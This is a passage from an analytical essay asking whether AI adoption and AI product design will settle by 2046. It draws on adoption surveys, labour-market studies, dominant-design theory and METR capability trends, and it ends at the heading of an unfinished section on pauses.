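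The total share of hours is rising by less than 1.5 percentage points a year, so it would already count as settled under the two-point rule. But it's much more likely to be at the slow beginning of an S-curve than at the end. Slow growth is good evidence of settling only if use has already sped up and then slowed.

Many users also use AI only occasionally. In the Gallup survey, 13 percent of workers used AI every day. The Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) found that 30 percent of people who use AI at work had not done so in the previous week.

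### Handing over whole tasks

Hours of use don't measure how much work people hand over to AI. An accountant who checks a paragraph with a chatbot and one who has an agent prepare a whole tax return may both report an hour of assisted work. Anthropic studies how people use its Claude models in a series called the Anthropic Economic Index. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that people handed over a complete task, with little further discussion, in 39 percent of conversations in August 2025, up from 27 percent about eight months earlier. When businesses connected their own software to Claude, 77 percent of the use was automated in this way or nearly so.

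Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) suggests that people delegate more when they switch to agents. It compares chat and Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, with Claude Code, an agent built mainly for programming. A typical conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds in chat or Cowork but only a single instruction in Claude Code. People also gave the same model more freedom in Claude Code, so the form of the product matters as well as the model's ability.

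Claude is also reaching more kinds of work. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026) reports from the Index that Claude handled at least a quarter of the tasks in 49 percent of jobs by February 2026, up from 36 percent in January 2025. The typical person in those jobs may use it for less than a quarter of their tasks, since different people may use it for different ones. About 30 percent of the Claude users who answered Anthropic's survey work in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 percent of American workers.

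Claude use is heavily concentrated in rich countries. Appel and colleagues divide each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a score of 1 means average use per working-age person. Israel scored 7 and Singapore 4.6, while India scored 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2.

According to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), the gap between countries has since widened, with the top 20 countries' share of use per head rising from 45 to 48 percent. Within the United States, the share of the ten leading states fell from 40 to 38 percent. These figures cover only Anthropic's models, and people elsewhere may prefer a competitor's. But they suggest that American surveys could show settled use in the 2040s while use was still growing fast among billions of people in other countries.

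### Hiring, pay and productivity

AI clearly saves time on individual tasks. In *AI and jobs*, a review of the evidence, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) report productivity gains of about 20 to 60 percent in controlled trials and 15 to 30 percent in field experiments at workplaces. The tracker's figures work out to a saving of about 20 minutes for every hour American workers use AI, but the total saving is small because they use it for so few hours. It may not raise a company's output either, since staff can spend the extra minutes on something less useful.

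AI's clearest effect on jobs so far is on the hiring of young people. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 16 percent relative to other workers, according to a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that Esposito and Zhang cite. By August 2026, a similar measure from the data company Revelio Labs showed a gap of 20 percent. In Denmark, however, researchers found no effect on earnings or hours two years after workers adopted AI, and could rule out an effect of more than 2 percent.

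Employers seem to find it easier to leave a job unfilled than to dismiss someone. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but less hiring. They also said the most valuable uses often required them to reorganise jobs and workplaces.

Esposito and Zhang explain why AI could change so much work without a visible change in total employment. In their model, existing firms use AI to do the same work with fewer people, while founders use it to start new products that later need staff. They assume that AI becomes 50 percent more efficient and that starting a project takes 25 percent less effort. They then compare a sudden gain in efficiency with one spread over seven years, roughly the pace at which workers have taken up AI.

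| | Sudden gain | Gain spread over seven years |
|---|---|---|
| Largest fall in hours of paid work | 4.6% | 0.23% |
| When the fall is largest | At once | After 3.8 years |
| When hours recover | After about 3 years | After about 7 years |
| Change in hours after 15 years | +0.3% | +0.3% |

When the gain spreads slowly, new work appears almost as quickly as old work disappears. Payroll statistics would barely change, even though many people were doing different work.

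Esposito and Zhang then looked at 72 American industries between late 2022 and early 2026. Existing workplaces lost jobs equal to 14.7 percent of 2019 employment in industries more exposed to language models and 12.5 percent in less exposed ones, a gap well within the margin of error. New workplaces more than made up for the losses overall. This is strong evidence against a sudden gain of the size Esposito and Zhang assume. But a gain spread over seven years would look much the same in payrolls as no effect. Steady employment therefore doesn't show that AI has already had its effect on work, or that it won't have one.

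The effect may appear first in new companies. Studies that Esposito and Zhang review find that 10 to 20 percent more firms have started up in industries where AI can do more of a founder's work. During the computing era, firms founded in 1978 or later came to hold 42 percent of American jobs by 1998. At the same rate, firms that existed in 2026 would still hold more than half of the jobs in 2046, and they would have to reorganise around AI.

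### Is AI spreading unusually fast?

Appel and colleagues call the speed of AI adoption "unprecedented". They point out that the share of American employees using AI at work rose from 20 to 40 percent in two years, and that the internet took around five years to reach adoption rates that AI reached in two. They say AI spread this fast because it is useful for many things, runs on equipment people already have and needs no special training.

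In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor, who look at depth of use, "completely disagree". They also think a popular chart comparing ChatGPT's early growth with that of Facebook, Netflix and Spotify is misleading. Facebook was of little use to people until their friends joined, Netflix required a subscription, and Spotify was initially open only by invitation. Threads, a social network from Instagram's owner, grew at least as fast as ChatGPT at first but later proved somewhat disappointing.

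Esposito and Zhang take a position between the two and describe AI's spread at work as fast but not unprecedented. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of starting date. AI had reached a third of workers less than two years after ChatGPT's release, but more than five years after GPT-2's.

The comparison with electricity mixes two kinds of measure. The share of factory power that came from electric motors shows how much of the work electricity did, so it is closer to AI's 6.3 percent of working hours than to the 45 percent of workers who use AI. By this measure, AI has spread no faster than electricity, which supplied a tenth of factory power after eight years. The comparison is loose, since an hour of assistance and a unit of power are quite different things. A better test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view would compare hours of AI use with the hours office workers spent on computers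 in the early 1980s, but neither side offers such figures.

Both sides can therefore be right, because they measure different things. AI has reached people unusually quickly, but most of them still do most of their work without it.

### Forecasts for 2030 and beyond

Experts expect use to deepen. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, including Narayanan, 2025) collected forecasts from 339 people in industry, universities and policy. The median expert expected generative AI to assist 18 percent of American working hours in 2030. The panel also forecast 4 percent for 2025 and 8 percent for 2027, according to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a page on a small prediction market. Use was 6.3 percent in spring 2026, in line with these forecasts.

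For the share to reach 18 percent by 2030, more people would have to use AI, and users would have to rely on it for more of their work. If the number of users follows the curve above, about two thirds of workers will use AI in a given week in 2030, and they would need its help for more than a quarter of their hours, compared with 16 percent now. Traders on the prediction market were very uncertain about the median. They gave a 15 percent chance that the share would stay below 10 percent and a 20 percent chance that it would pass 50 percent, though few people had placed bets.

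The same experts expect 15 percent of American adults to use AI for companionship every day in 2030, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that they expect the share to double by 2040. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projects that AI will add most to annual growth in 2032, after which its contribution will fade as adoption nears its ceiling. The projected gain in the level of productivity still rises from 1.5 percent in 2035 to nearly 3 percent in 2055. The projection assumes that adoption will level off, so it is not independent evidence for that outcome.

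A logistic curve through the two figures for assisted hours, 4.1 and 6.3 percent, gives about 8 percent in 2027 and 16 to 18 percent in 2030, almost exactly what the experts predicted. After that, the curve's path depends on its ceiling. If AI could eventually assist every working hour, growth would not fall below two percentage points a year until about 2046, ten years later than for the number of users, and depth would fail the test. If the ceiling were half of all hours, growth would fall below that rate in about 2039 and depth would pass. The data cover too little of the curve to show which ceiling is closer to the truth.

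Depth could also keep growing after the share of assisted hours reaches its limit, because agents can work unattended. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Few companies are likely to use AI as heavily as one that makes it, and even there people had trouble keeping up, since non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. But if other firms move in the same direction, the number of people using AI could level off in the 2030s while the amount of work each person hands over keeps rising in the 2040s.

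## Whether AI products are settling on a standard design

The number of people using AI could level off in the 2030s while the product they use is still changing form. Makers of other products tried many forms before most settled on one. An American buying a car in 1905 could choose between steam, electricity and petrol, and between three wheels and four, according to the National Academies Press' *The Evolution of Technology*. By the early 1970s, American cars differed mainly in styling. Economists call a form that most makers and buyers treat as standard a dominant design. Once there is one, competition shifts to cost and refinement.

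### From many designs to one

In the 1970s, William Abernathy and James Utterback developed the usual account of how products settle on a standard design. At first nobody knows what customers will want most, so firms try different designs and build them with skilled workers and general-purpose tools. Eventually one combination of existing ideas wins most of the market. Firms can then buy specialised machinery that makes this design cheaply but can make little else. Changing the design becomes expensive, so firms mostly make improvements that the same production line can handle. When Ford replaced the Model T with the Model A, it had to close its factories for nine months and lost the lead to General Motors.

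AI companies can change a chat window overnight because they have no assembly line to rebuild. If a standard form of AI becomes hard to change, it will more likely be because customers have built their habits and procedures around it.

The time from first product to standard has varied widely.

| Product | First on sale | Standard design | Years between | Same age for AI, counted from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
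| Personal computer | 1977 | IBM PC, 1981 | 4 | 2026 |
| Car (United States) | 1895 | Ford Model T, 1908 | 13 | 2035 |
| Hard disk drive | 1956 | Maxtor drive, 1983 | 27 | 2049 |

To pass the test for 2046, the main form of AI has to be in place by 2041, when ChatGPT will be 19 years old. Personal computers and cars settled on a standard design within 19 years, but disk drives did not. The date for cars is open to dispute, however. *Dominant designs, innovation shocks, and the follower's dilemma* (Argyres, Bigelow and Nickerson) treats the Model T as an unexpectedly popular product that disrupted the industry before a dominant design emerged. If the closed steel bodies of the 1920s set the standard instead, cars took about 30 years, which would also be too long to pass the test.

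Some products never get a single standard design. European carmakers kept using different engines, suspensions and transmissions long after American carmakers had converged on similar ones. Britain taxed horsepower, which favoured engines with narrow cylinders, and France had a 90 percent tariff on imported cars in 1931. Drivers' tastes also differed between countries. American, European and Chinese users of AI could likewise end up with different products if their laws and tastes remain very different.

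A standard may not last, either. The Model T dominated the American market for almost 20 years, until buyers came to expect a roomy, comfortable car with a roof. Cars would have passed the 2046 test in 1919, when the industry was 24 years old, because the Model T had also been the leading design in 1914, but they would have failed it ten years later.

A standard design does not necessarily slow technical progress. *Strategies for Survival in Fast-Changing Industries* (Christensen, Suarez and Utterback, 1996) traced the standard disk drive to four innovations, including a sealed housing that kept out dust and control electronics inside the drive. Four different companies introduced them, and a fifth, Maxtor, was the first to combine them. Makers then cut the design time for a new model from 30 months to about 12. The cost of storing a megabyte fell from about $22 in 1984 to $3.30 in 1990.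 AI models could improve just as quickly inside a product whose form hardly changed.

### Breakthroughs that reopen the contest

Anderson and Tushman argued in 1990 that this process repeats. A breakthrough starts an "era of ferment", in which rival versions of the new technology compete with one another and with the old one. This competition ends when one design becomes dominant, and firms then make small improvements until the next breakthrough. Battery-powered cars, for example, have reopened a choice of engine that American carmakers had settled a century earlier.

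Anderson and Tushman tested the idea on cement, glass and minicomputers, with records going back to 1888 for cement. Where patents did not interfere, a single standard generally followed each breakthrough. The original breakthrough never became the standard, and the standard was always behind the best technology of its day. If AI follows this pattern, the eventual standard will not be ChatGPT as it was in 2022, and it will probably do less than the most advanced systems on sale. Most of the technical progress in the three industries came after a breakthrough and before a standard emerged, so if AI has not yet settled on a design, we would expect it to progress rapidly.

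### Why most of the makers disappear

The number of American carmakers reached 272 in 1909 and fell to 9 by 1941, even though the market for cars had grown enormously. Klepper (2001), in *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital*, explains this shakeout by the returns to research. Leaving out random setbacks, a firm's cost per car in Klepper's model is:

cost per car = c − a × g(r)

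Here c is a cost that all firms share, r is what the firm spends on research, and a measures how good it is at research. The function g rises with spending, but more and more slowly. Rivals copy every improvement after one period, so the firm has only that long to profit from it.

Suppose a research project costs $1 million and saves $10 per car. A firm that makes 200,000 cars would save $2 million, while one that makes 20,000 would save only $200,000 and lose money on the project. Large firms therefore do more research and have lower costs. Because fast growth is expensive, the largest firms tend to be capable ones that started early. As prices fall, newcomers can no longer make a profit and weaker firms close. In the United States, 82 firms started making cars in 1907, but only 15 did so from 1923 to 1966.

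Economists disagree about whether a dominant design sets off the shakeout. Klepper and Simons (1997) studied cars, tyres, televisions and penicillin in *Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms* and concluded that it does not. The two did coincide in disk drives, which more than 50 firms made in 1983, the year of Maxtor's drive, and about half as many made in 1989. The number of PC makers peaked at 286 in 1987, six years after the IBM PC appeared, according to the Open University's *Live fast, die young*. This mixed evidence is another reason to treat a shakeout among AI companies as weak evidence of settling.

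Klepper's reasoning fits AI models well, because a developer pays to train a model once and can spread the cost over all its customers. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, predicted that a few companies would come to control the most capable models and most newcomers would have to build applications on top of them. They put more weight on things that are hard to obtain, such as computing power, private data and the ability to serve millions of users, than on patents or secrecy.

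### The layers of an AI product

Johann Peter Murmann and Koen Frenken argued in 2006 that asking whether a whole product has a dominant design is too crude. A car, its engine and the engine's fuel system can each have their own standard. Some parts affect many of the product's functions, so changing one of them means redesigning much of the rest. Murmann and Frenken call these parts the core and expect them to stay the same while makers keep experimenting with the others. Carmakers, for instance, chose petrol long before Ford settled on the V-8 engine.

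AI products have layers too, and some have been stable for much longer than others.

| Layer | What has stayed the same | What changed in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Developers have trained most large models on graphics processors, mainly Nvidia's, since soon after 2012 | Rival chips gained ground; in October 2025 Anthropic arranged to use up to a million of Google's |
| Architecture | Nearly all leading language models have been transformers since soon after 2017 | Some developers replaced part of the transformer, as Alibaba did in Qwen3.5 |
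| Training | Since 2022, models have learned to predict text and then learned from people's ratings of their answers | Developers added much more training on problems with checkable answers |
| Links to tools | The Model Context Protocol has existed since November 2024 | OpenAI and Google adopted it, and Anthropic handed it to a foundation |
| User's product | Most people have used AI through a chat window since November 2022 | Companies launched agents for programming and office work, then tools for running teams of agents |
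| Pricing | Individuals have been able to subscribe for about $20 a month since early 2023 | OpenAI began testing advertisements, and sellers of agents tried charging by use or by result |

The transformer is the clearest example of a core part. It compares each piece of a text with the others, a step called attention. Doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons, so long documents take a lot of computation. Alibaba's Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, therefore uses standard attention in only a quarter of its layers and a method that needs less computation in the rest. Someone chatting with it would not notice the difference. Developers have also spent years adapting chips and software to transformers, so a completely different design would have to be much better to be worth switching to.

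A new training method can change an AI product much more than a new chip does. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a way to improve a model's reasoning by rewarding it for correct answers to mathematics and programming problems. This kind of training made models better at working through long chains of steps, which agents depend on. AI products are therefore unlikely to settle on a standard design while developers are still finding training methods that let models do new kinds of work.

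### A common plug for tools

Agents need access to other software, such as a calendar or a customer database. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in November 2024, is a common format for these connections. A program uses it to list what it can do, and the AI application uses it to send requests and get back results. Developers connecting 10 AI applications to 200 programs might otherwise have to write 2,000 separate links, one for each pair. With a shared format, they only need to adapt each application and each program once, for a total of 210 adaptations.

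Modems, which let computers exchange data over telephone lines, became standard in two ways. History of Computer Communications' *Appendix A* describes how Hayes, an early maker of modems for personal computers, invented a set of commands that all later makers had to copy. A standards body chose the V.32 design for a faster kind of modem. The Model Context Protocol partly resembles both cases. It began as Anthropic's own format, rivals adopted it during 2025, and that December Anthropic gave it to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation, which looks after shared software.

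This layer of AI has converged faster than any other, with the main competitors adopting the standard about a year after it was published. But a shared connection standard may help keep the other layers unsettled, because a company that has connected its database once can try a new model or a new kind of agent without redoing the work.

### Chat windows, agents and prices

Chat is the best candidate so far as a standard design for AI products. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, kept the same chat window but took longer to answer. In early 2026, the firms in Chatterji and colleagues' study still used little from OpenAI besides chat.

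Agents are a bigger change, because the user hands over a job and comes back for the result. Anthropic's Claude Code, released in February 2025, can edit a programmer's files and run tests. A year later, Anthropic added a feature that lets one agent divide a job among several others. Agents change who does the work and who checks it, so an observer in 2046 should count chat and agents as separate forms, even though people still give instructions in ordinary language, as they did in 2022.

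Prices have begun to change along with the product. A flat monthly fee works if customers ask a few questions a day, but an agent can run all night. In August 2025 Anthropic introduced weekly limits for subscribers after some ran Claude Code around the clock. The software company Intercom charges 99 cents for each customer query that its agent resolves and nothing for the rest. Employers can compare such a price with a wage, but this kind of pricing only makes sense for work where both sides can agree on what counts as finished.

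### How often models and suppliers change

AI companies replace individual models quickly. OpenAI offered GPT-4 in ChatGPT for about 25 months, and Anthropic sold Claude 3 Opus for 22. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from developers in July 2025, less than five months after giving them access. The top-ranked model also changes often. GPT-4 held first place for most of a year on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in March 2024. Over the following twelve months, OpenAI, Google and xAI each held first place at some point.

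New models can come out quickly even when a product's design is stable, just as the disk drive makers brought out new models faster after they had agreed on a design. Customers' behaviour is better evidence of whether AI products are settling. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Is GenAI Heading for a Tech Monopoly?* summarises a May 2025 survey of 323 business leaders, nearly 90 percent of whom said their organisations used generative AI. Most of those organisations used several suppliers at once, such as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Claude. They may do this to avoid depending on one company while the technology is young.

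Few businesses drop a supplier altogether. The investment firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 150 technical decision-makers in mid-2025 and found that 11 percent had switched suppliers in the past year, 66 percent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier, and 23 percent had changed nothing. Menlo also estimated that OpenAI's share of business spending on language models had fallen from 50 to 25 percent since 2023, while Anthropic had moved into first place. Menlo invests in Anthropic, so its market share figures deserve some caution. Shares can shift this much with little switching when spending is growing fast, because customers can keep their old supplier and give most of their new business to another.

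New companies are still entering the market. More than three quarters of AI venture capital deals in 2025 were early-stage, a record share, according to SPRI, a South Korean software policy institute. SPRI found no clear shakeout and no fall in the number of entrants. It did find a possible sign of concentration in the size of later-stage deals, which averaged $131 million, about eleven times the early-stage average. The Harvard article counts roughly 1,600 firms making applications, but far fewer in the layers that supply them.

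Counts of firms can also miss a kind of exit that has been common among model developers. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, Amazon hired the founders of Adept, and Google hired those of Character.AI. All three start-ups stayed in business but stopped competing to build the most advanced models. Mike Lenox of the UVA Darden business school thinks a broader shakeout is likely. Its timing is very hard to predict. In the industries Jovanovic and Tse examined, shakeouts began after between 2 years (fluorescent lamps) and 63 years (zips).

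### A forecast from 2023

In May 2023, Xavier Ferràs-Hernández, Petra Nylund and Alexander Brem predicted in *The Emergence of Dominant Designs in Artificial Intelligence* that the dominant business model would include "AI as a service", with customers renting AI over the internet instead of owning it. The University of Stuttgart's *New business standards in the age of AI* (2023) adds that a few large platforms would have enough computing power to supply everyone, and other companies would sell products with "AI Inside", much as computer makers once advertised their Intel chips.

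The University of Stuttgart's forecast was largely right. Most people and businesses do rent AI, by subscription or by usage. In January 2026 Apple announced that Google's Gemini models would support a new version of its assistant, Siri, which is close to the forecast's idea of "AI Inside". The forecast was less accurate about the suppliers. It listed Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but OpenAI and Anthropic became leading suppliers in their own right, though both rely on the large cloud companies for computing power. Many organisations also download free models and run them on their own machines.

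The forecast was also fairly safe, because ChatGPT was already a rented service when the forecast appeared. Even if companies settle on renting out AI, the product could still change, since customers can rent a chatbot or a team of agents in the same way.

In a 2026 essay that the investment firm Marcellus quotes at length, Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School calls the present a period of "structured ferment", in which AI products have no dominant design and there has been no shakeout so far. Even the transformer might turn out to be one of several architectures. Lakhani adds that some companies may already be building lasting advantages in computing power and distribution. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Building on AI's Unfinished Foundation* takes a similar view and advises companies to invest in things that would stay useful if the architecture changed.

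Lakhani compares AI companies to the carmakers of both the 1900s and 1926, but only the earlier comparison fits, because by the 1920s Ford and General Motors made more than 60 percent of American cars. Lakhani also seems too doubtful about the transformer, which has lasted nine years, through several changes in everything built on it. The doubt is more convincing when applied to the products people use, since agents have been on general sale for less than two years.

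### Recognising a standard in time

Researchers who study dominant designs generally accept that people can identify one only in hindsight. If so, Lakhani cannot know that AI lacks one, and the standard product of 2046 may already be on sale. The test for 2046 avoids this problem because it will be applied in hindsight, but the problem is serious for a forecast made in 2026.

The disk drive data suggest that observers can identify a standard design before it fully takes over. The sealed housing was in 1 percent of new drives in 1975, 12 percent in 1980 and 88 percent in 1985. Anyone counting new models would have seen the standard coming in the early 1980s, well before 1990, when 98 percent of drives had all four features. A future standard can still be rare early on, as sealed drives were in 1975, two years after IBM began selling them. A similar count for AI would measure the share of users,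 or of new products, that rely on chat, agents or something else.

Such a count can still mislead. In 1982, 42 percent of new disk drives used a cheap motor that moved the reading head in fixed steps. Disks expand slightly when they warm up, so once makers packed the tracks closely together, the steps no longer matched them. By 1987 most makers had gone back to an older type of motor that could adjust its position continuously. The same could happen to agents. They may keep gaining users while the jobs are short, then lose them if people find that they cannot check the results of longer jobs.

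## How continuing progress in AI keeps use from settling

A firm that has settled on one kind of AI product may still have to change how it works when a better model arrives. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which each participant had eight hours to make the same AI training program run faster. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. An employer who had planned a team's week around the older model would have had to replan it.

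### A gap that never closes

The capability frontier is the most that the best AI models can do at a given date. Everyday practice uses only part of it. Suppose the logarithm of frontier capability rises by g each year, which means that capability grows by the same factor every year. Suppose also that practice closes the gap at a rate of λ (the Greek letter lambda) a year, so that a λ of 0.2 means 20 percent a year, applied continuously. Then:

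yearly change in the gap = g − λ × gap

The gap behaves like the water in a bath with the tap running and the plug out. The fuller the bath, the faster it drains, until water leaves as fast as it comes in. The gap likewise tends towards g/λ, where the two terms cancel out, and it never closes while g stays above zero.

At that point practice changes exactly as fast as the frontier, whatever λ is. Firms that adopt AI quickly stay closer to the frontier than slow ones, but they must change just as much each year. Easier adoption would therefore not settle the use of AI while models kept improving.

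If progress stops, g falls to zero and the gap shrinks:

gap after t years = starting gap × e^(−λt)

Closing 90 percent of the gap takes ln(10)/λ years, or about 2.3/λ. The pace of change in practice is proportional to the gap, so it also falls by 90 percent in that time.

| λ | How far practice trails a steadily advancing frontier | Time to close 90% of the gap after progress stops | When progress must stop for this to happen by December 2046 |
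|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 17 years | 38 years | 2008 (already too late) |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 23 years | 2023 (already too late) |
| 0.2 | 5 years | 11.5 years | 2035 |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 4.6 years | 2042 |

The test for 2046 is stricter because it requires AI use to have been calm since 2041. For that to happen, progress would have to stop by about 2030 if λ is 0.2, or by about 2037 if λ is 0.5.

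These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured λ for AI. Factories in favourable places took ten to twenty years to rebuild around electricity, which corresponds to a λ of roughly 0.1 to 0.2. The United States as a whole took thirty to forty years, which corresponds to 0.06 to 0.08. Some uses of AI have spread faster. Bengio and colleagues report that coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years of release, while medical AI that matches doctors' accuracy in research typically needs another three to five years for approval, integration and training. So λ may be 0.5 for programmers and 0.1 for hospitals. The formula assumes that people always want to catch up with the frontier, which is doubtful for some tasks.

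### How fast the frontier is moving

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of g. To estimate them, METR has skilled people and AI models attempt the same tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow about a hundredfold while a firm spent two years reorganising around AI. Managers who planned around an agent that could handle a day's work would end up with one that could handle several months' work.

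How fast time horizons grow depends on the period and the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gave a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024. The November doubling time, about 110 days, is much shorter than the long-run one but does not show a further acceleration since January. Even at the long-run pace, time horizons would grow about thirteenfold during a two-year reorganisation.

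Long tasks are hard to measure. The January test had 228 tasks, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. Cotra (2026) describes how quickly this became a problem in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January, Cotra forecast that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. METR soon estimated Opus 4.6 at around 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours, and by March Cotra considered the forecast much too low. But METR's November figure of up to 27 hours, on harder tasks, was close to the original forecast.

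METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons grow is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. The check could not rule out that METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time as well.

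Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so the tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing scale of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. The formula's "logarithm of capability" is therefore a convenient fiction, and a hundredfold longer time horizon does not mean that AI is a hundred times more useful.

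The most serious objection is that computers can check the answers to most of these tasks, which makes it easier to train models on them. The research group Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics. METR's November update added some tasks that require judgement, including one in which models designed new tests of AI for METR to use. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR rated the best model "borderline above the bar" on this task, while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

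*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such measurements with data on the work that employees at OpenAI and Google give to AI. At an 80 percent success rate, real tasks had a horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart gave figures 33 and 41 times higher. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. Naam derived the higher figures by converting from another index of AI ability, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the conversion alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

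If Naam is right, g is much lower for ordinary work than METR's chart suggests, and practice has to change less each year to keep up. But g is still above zero, so the gap would not close.

### Money, chips and electricity

Progress in AI has depended on developers using several times more computing power each year. Money and the supply of chips will probably limit this growth first, followed closely by the supply of electricity.

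Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast of capital spending by nine large cloud companies, including Google, Amazon and Alibaba. The research firm TrendForce forecasts that their spending will rise by 106 percent in 2026, to $957 billion, and by 60 percent in 2027, to more than $1.5 trillion. If it kept growing by 60 percent a year, it would pass $6 trillion in 2030, or about 5 percent of the world's current annual output.

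The leading AI companies can grow faster than this for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year, and the world's about threefold. If they started with a fifth of the total and both kept up OpenAI's pace, the two companies would have about 80 percent within five years. After that, their compute could keep growing fourfold a year only if the industry more than doubled its spending every year. Epoch AI thinks this is possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

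Construction times add to the delay. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI estimated that an ordinary data centre takes one to two years to build, a very large one or its power plant two to three, and an advanced chip factory four to five. Investors want to see what one round of spending earns before they commit to a much larger one, so longer construction times delay each later round. Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait, which would delay the first trillion-dollar computing cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

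Spending on AI is unlikely to collapse in the next year or two. In August, *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory* (Shilov, 2026) reported on purchases that large technology companies had already promised to make. In November, *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) found that financial analysts were lowering their spending forecasts, even though companies that rent out chips said they had customers lined up for years ahead.

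Electricity is harder to expand than chip production. A course page at Stanford puts the growth of energy capacity at 15 percent a year, against 45 percent for chips. The world's AI compute tripled in 2025, however, so the page cannot be right, for the present, to treat energy as the limit on all usable compute. AI companies can outgrow the power supply by using more efficient chips and taking electricity that would have gone elsewhere, but only for a while. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. If that capacity kept tripling each year, it would reach about 460 gigawatts in 2030, close to the average electricity use of the United States.

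Local opposition makes it harder to find sites for data centres. In November 2026, American voters sided against the industry in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states ("Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure", Political Wire, November 2026). For now, such votes will mostly delay projects and push them to other towns or countries. The effect would be much greater if whole states or national governments also opposed data centres.

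### Why a slowdown is not a stop

These limits should slow the growth of compute around 2030, which is roughly when progress would have to stop for the test to be passed at a λ of 0.2. But slower growth in compute would not end progress. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a "wall". Even if companies spent the same amount every year, they would still add chips to their stock, and newer chips would do more for the same money.

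Developers also keep finding ways to get more from the same compute. Bengio and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms become about three times more efficient each year (the range is two to six). If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, their combined effect grows twelvefold. If compute then stopped growing, efficiency alone would still give a threefold gain each year, which is 44 percent of the earlier pace on a logarithmic scale. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms, but g would reach zero only if efficiency also stopped improving.

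Developers could also run out of ways to improve models. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the public internet holds about ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of high-quality text, and that some models already train on nearly that much. Developers can have models generate more training material, but this works best in subjects such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. AI could therefore stop improving first at work that depends on judgement. The use of AI in law firms and hospitals might then settle while programmers were still adjusting to new models.

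The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, considers both a stall and continued progress in AI plausible by 2030. In scenarios that Bengio and colleagues include, it compares a stall to passenger aircraft, whose speed rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. It compares continued progress to computer chips, whose power doubled about every two years for five decades. Air travel kept changing even after aircraft speeds stopped rising, as wide-body jets and budget airlines arrived.

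No slowdown in AI progress is visible yet. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), Anthropic's models have recently improved almost twice as fast as before on the company's own index, perhaps partly because AI now does some of the research.

### Pauses

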